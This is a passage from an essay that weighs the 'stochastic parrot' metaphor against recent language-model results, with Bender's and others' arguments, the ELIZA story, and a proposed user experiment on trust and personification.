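It doesn't follow that the model contributed 63 points and the harness 37, because the same features would presumably do nothing for GPT-2. To separate their effects, an experimenter would have to run at least two models in both harnesses. If the adapter added 37 points to Astra's score but only two to an older model's, the gain would depend on the combination of model and adapter.

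The kettle shop could run into the same problem. Suppose its software supplier starts sending the model only the relevant page of the sales terms instead of all twenty. The assistant may then stop answering "30 days", although nobody has changed the model. An owner who recorded only the model's name would wrongly credit the model for the improvement.

### What successes can refute

A single success refutes a claim that something is impossible. Kempt and Lavie summarise Felin and Holweg's argument that language models can't achieve strict deduction because they lack experience of the world and so can't form causal expectations about it. But a proof that Lean accepts is a strict deduction. If OpenAI's account of its manuscripts is accurate, Felin and Holweg's claim is false as a claim about what these systems can produce. It might still be true of the language model's own process, because the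 strictness would come from Lean if a system guessed thousands of proofs and used Lean to reject the invalid ones.

Some predictions are less definite. Bender discusses the sentence "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence". A French translator has to decide whether "they" means the police ("elle") or the protesters ("ils" or "elles"). If "feared" were changed to "advocated", "they" would probably mean the protesters. Bender writes that patterns on the surface of the text can approximate this choice, but that in general it requires understanding the text and knowing about the social world. If a translation product chose correctly in 500 varied, newly written sentences of this kind, she would have to concede that it had some understanding, give up the claim that the task requires understanding, or explain why the sentences weren't general enough. Bender and Koller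 left themselves a similar choice in 2020, when they discussed translation systems trained without translated pairs.

The record of 2026 doesn't show why the systems improved. Between the two FrontierMath scores, developers may have changed the training text, the amount of reinforcement learning, the tools and the number of attempts at each problem. Some of the problems, or close variants of them, may also have entered the training text. To find the cause, outsiders would need versions of the system that differed in only one of these respects, which they rarely have for commercial models.

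Bender draws a stronger conclusion in a footnote to her article. She writes that people infer "capabilities" from a system's performance on a limited set of test questions, and she considers such claims unsupported without a theory of how the system produces the right outputs. She is right to distrust the inference, since 43 problems don't establish a general ability to do mathematics. But repeated success on new problems can also support a claim about what a system can do. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone knew how, because it kept working in new patients. Similarly, if a system keeps solving new problems of a certain kind, we have good reason to expect it to solve the next one.

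She also suggests that language models only output likely next words, and that the people who test them misinterpret this as reasoning. She calls this an "alternative hypothesis" to the claim that the models reason, even though she denies that "stochastic parrot" expresses a hypothesis. Like the parrot description, her alternative is consistent with both success and failure until somebody works out which problems should be harder if it is true, as McCoy and colleagues did for ciphers.

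Some objections to these products apply even if the products work. Salvaggio is concerned about who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, how much energy the systems use and whose work they replace. He points out that systems that didn't work wouldn't threaten anyone's job. If anything, Astra's scores give critics like him more reason for concern.

### The phrase as a warning

*In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay on how language models work, calls the metaphor a useful description and "stochastic" a near-perfect word for how developers train and run the models. Other defenders value the phrase mainly because it might stop people from treating a product as a person.

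The 2021 paper argued that readers imagine a speaker behind machine text. In her encyclopedia article, Bender adds that they do this by reflex, and that chatbots strengthen the illusion by taking turns in conversation and using "I".

Her example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It followed simple rules, such as answering "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected that anybody who saw the rules would realise that ELIZA understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and psychologists were excited about using it to give more people access to therapy.

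This story shows that the danger is real, but also gives us reason to doubt that a phrase can do much about it. If people imagine a mind by reflex, explaining the mechanism may not stop them, just as knowing that a film is fiction doesn't stop people from crying at it.

In a note to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Manheim doubts that this warning was the original purpose of the phrase and calls it a new justification. However, he also quotes the next paragraph of the 2021 paper, on people's readiness to take such text as the words of somebody accountable for it. So the warning was there from the start, although it was at least as much about accountability as about personhood.

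Bender also worries about the opposite mistake, treating people as machines. In a February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) listed ways in which AI research and sales dehumanise people, starting with the "computational metaphor", the idea that the brain is a computer. In her encyclopedia article, she treats Altman's reply that we are all stochastic parrots as an example of this metaphor.

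Kempt and Lavie think the phrase "stochastic parrot" may do harm, because somebody who knows little about language models and pictures a parrot might underestimate them, and so be more exposed to their risks and see less need for regulation. This is plausible, but they give no data. Salvaggio's impression that people stop listening comes from defending the phrase to people who worked on agents and are hardly typical users. *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025) discusses the metaphor's effect on public and educational debate, but through an interview with Bender, who is not a neutral witness.

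Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether the phrase "stochastic parrot" changes how people judge a chatbot's answers. The experiment wouldn't be difficult. One group of users would read the 2021 sentence that calls a language model a stochastic parrot, a second would read that the assistant gets about a quarter of its answers wrong, and a third would read nothing. All three groups would then see the assistant's answers to the same 40 questions, 30 right and 10 wrong, and decide which to accept.

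Suppose the people who read nothing accept 28 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. If those who read about parrots accept 27 and 4, the phrase has improved their judgement. If they accept 15 and 4, it has only made them suspicious of all answers, and they will make more mistakes than the people who read nothing. The group that read a plain error rate would show whether it works better than the metaphor.

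The experimenter would have to measure personification separately from trust. We can rely on a calculator without thinking of it as a person, and a user may feel sorry for a chatbot whose answers she doesn't believe. So the experimenter should also ask users whether the assistant meant what it wrote, and whether it would be unkind to insult it. If people who had read about "stochastic parrots" answered these questions the same way as everyone else, that would count against the phrase as a warning, even if it describes language models accurately.
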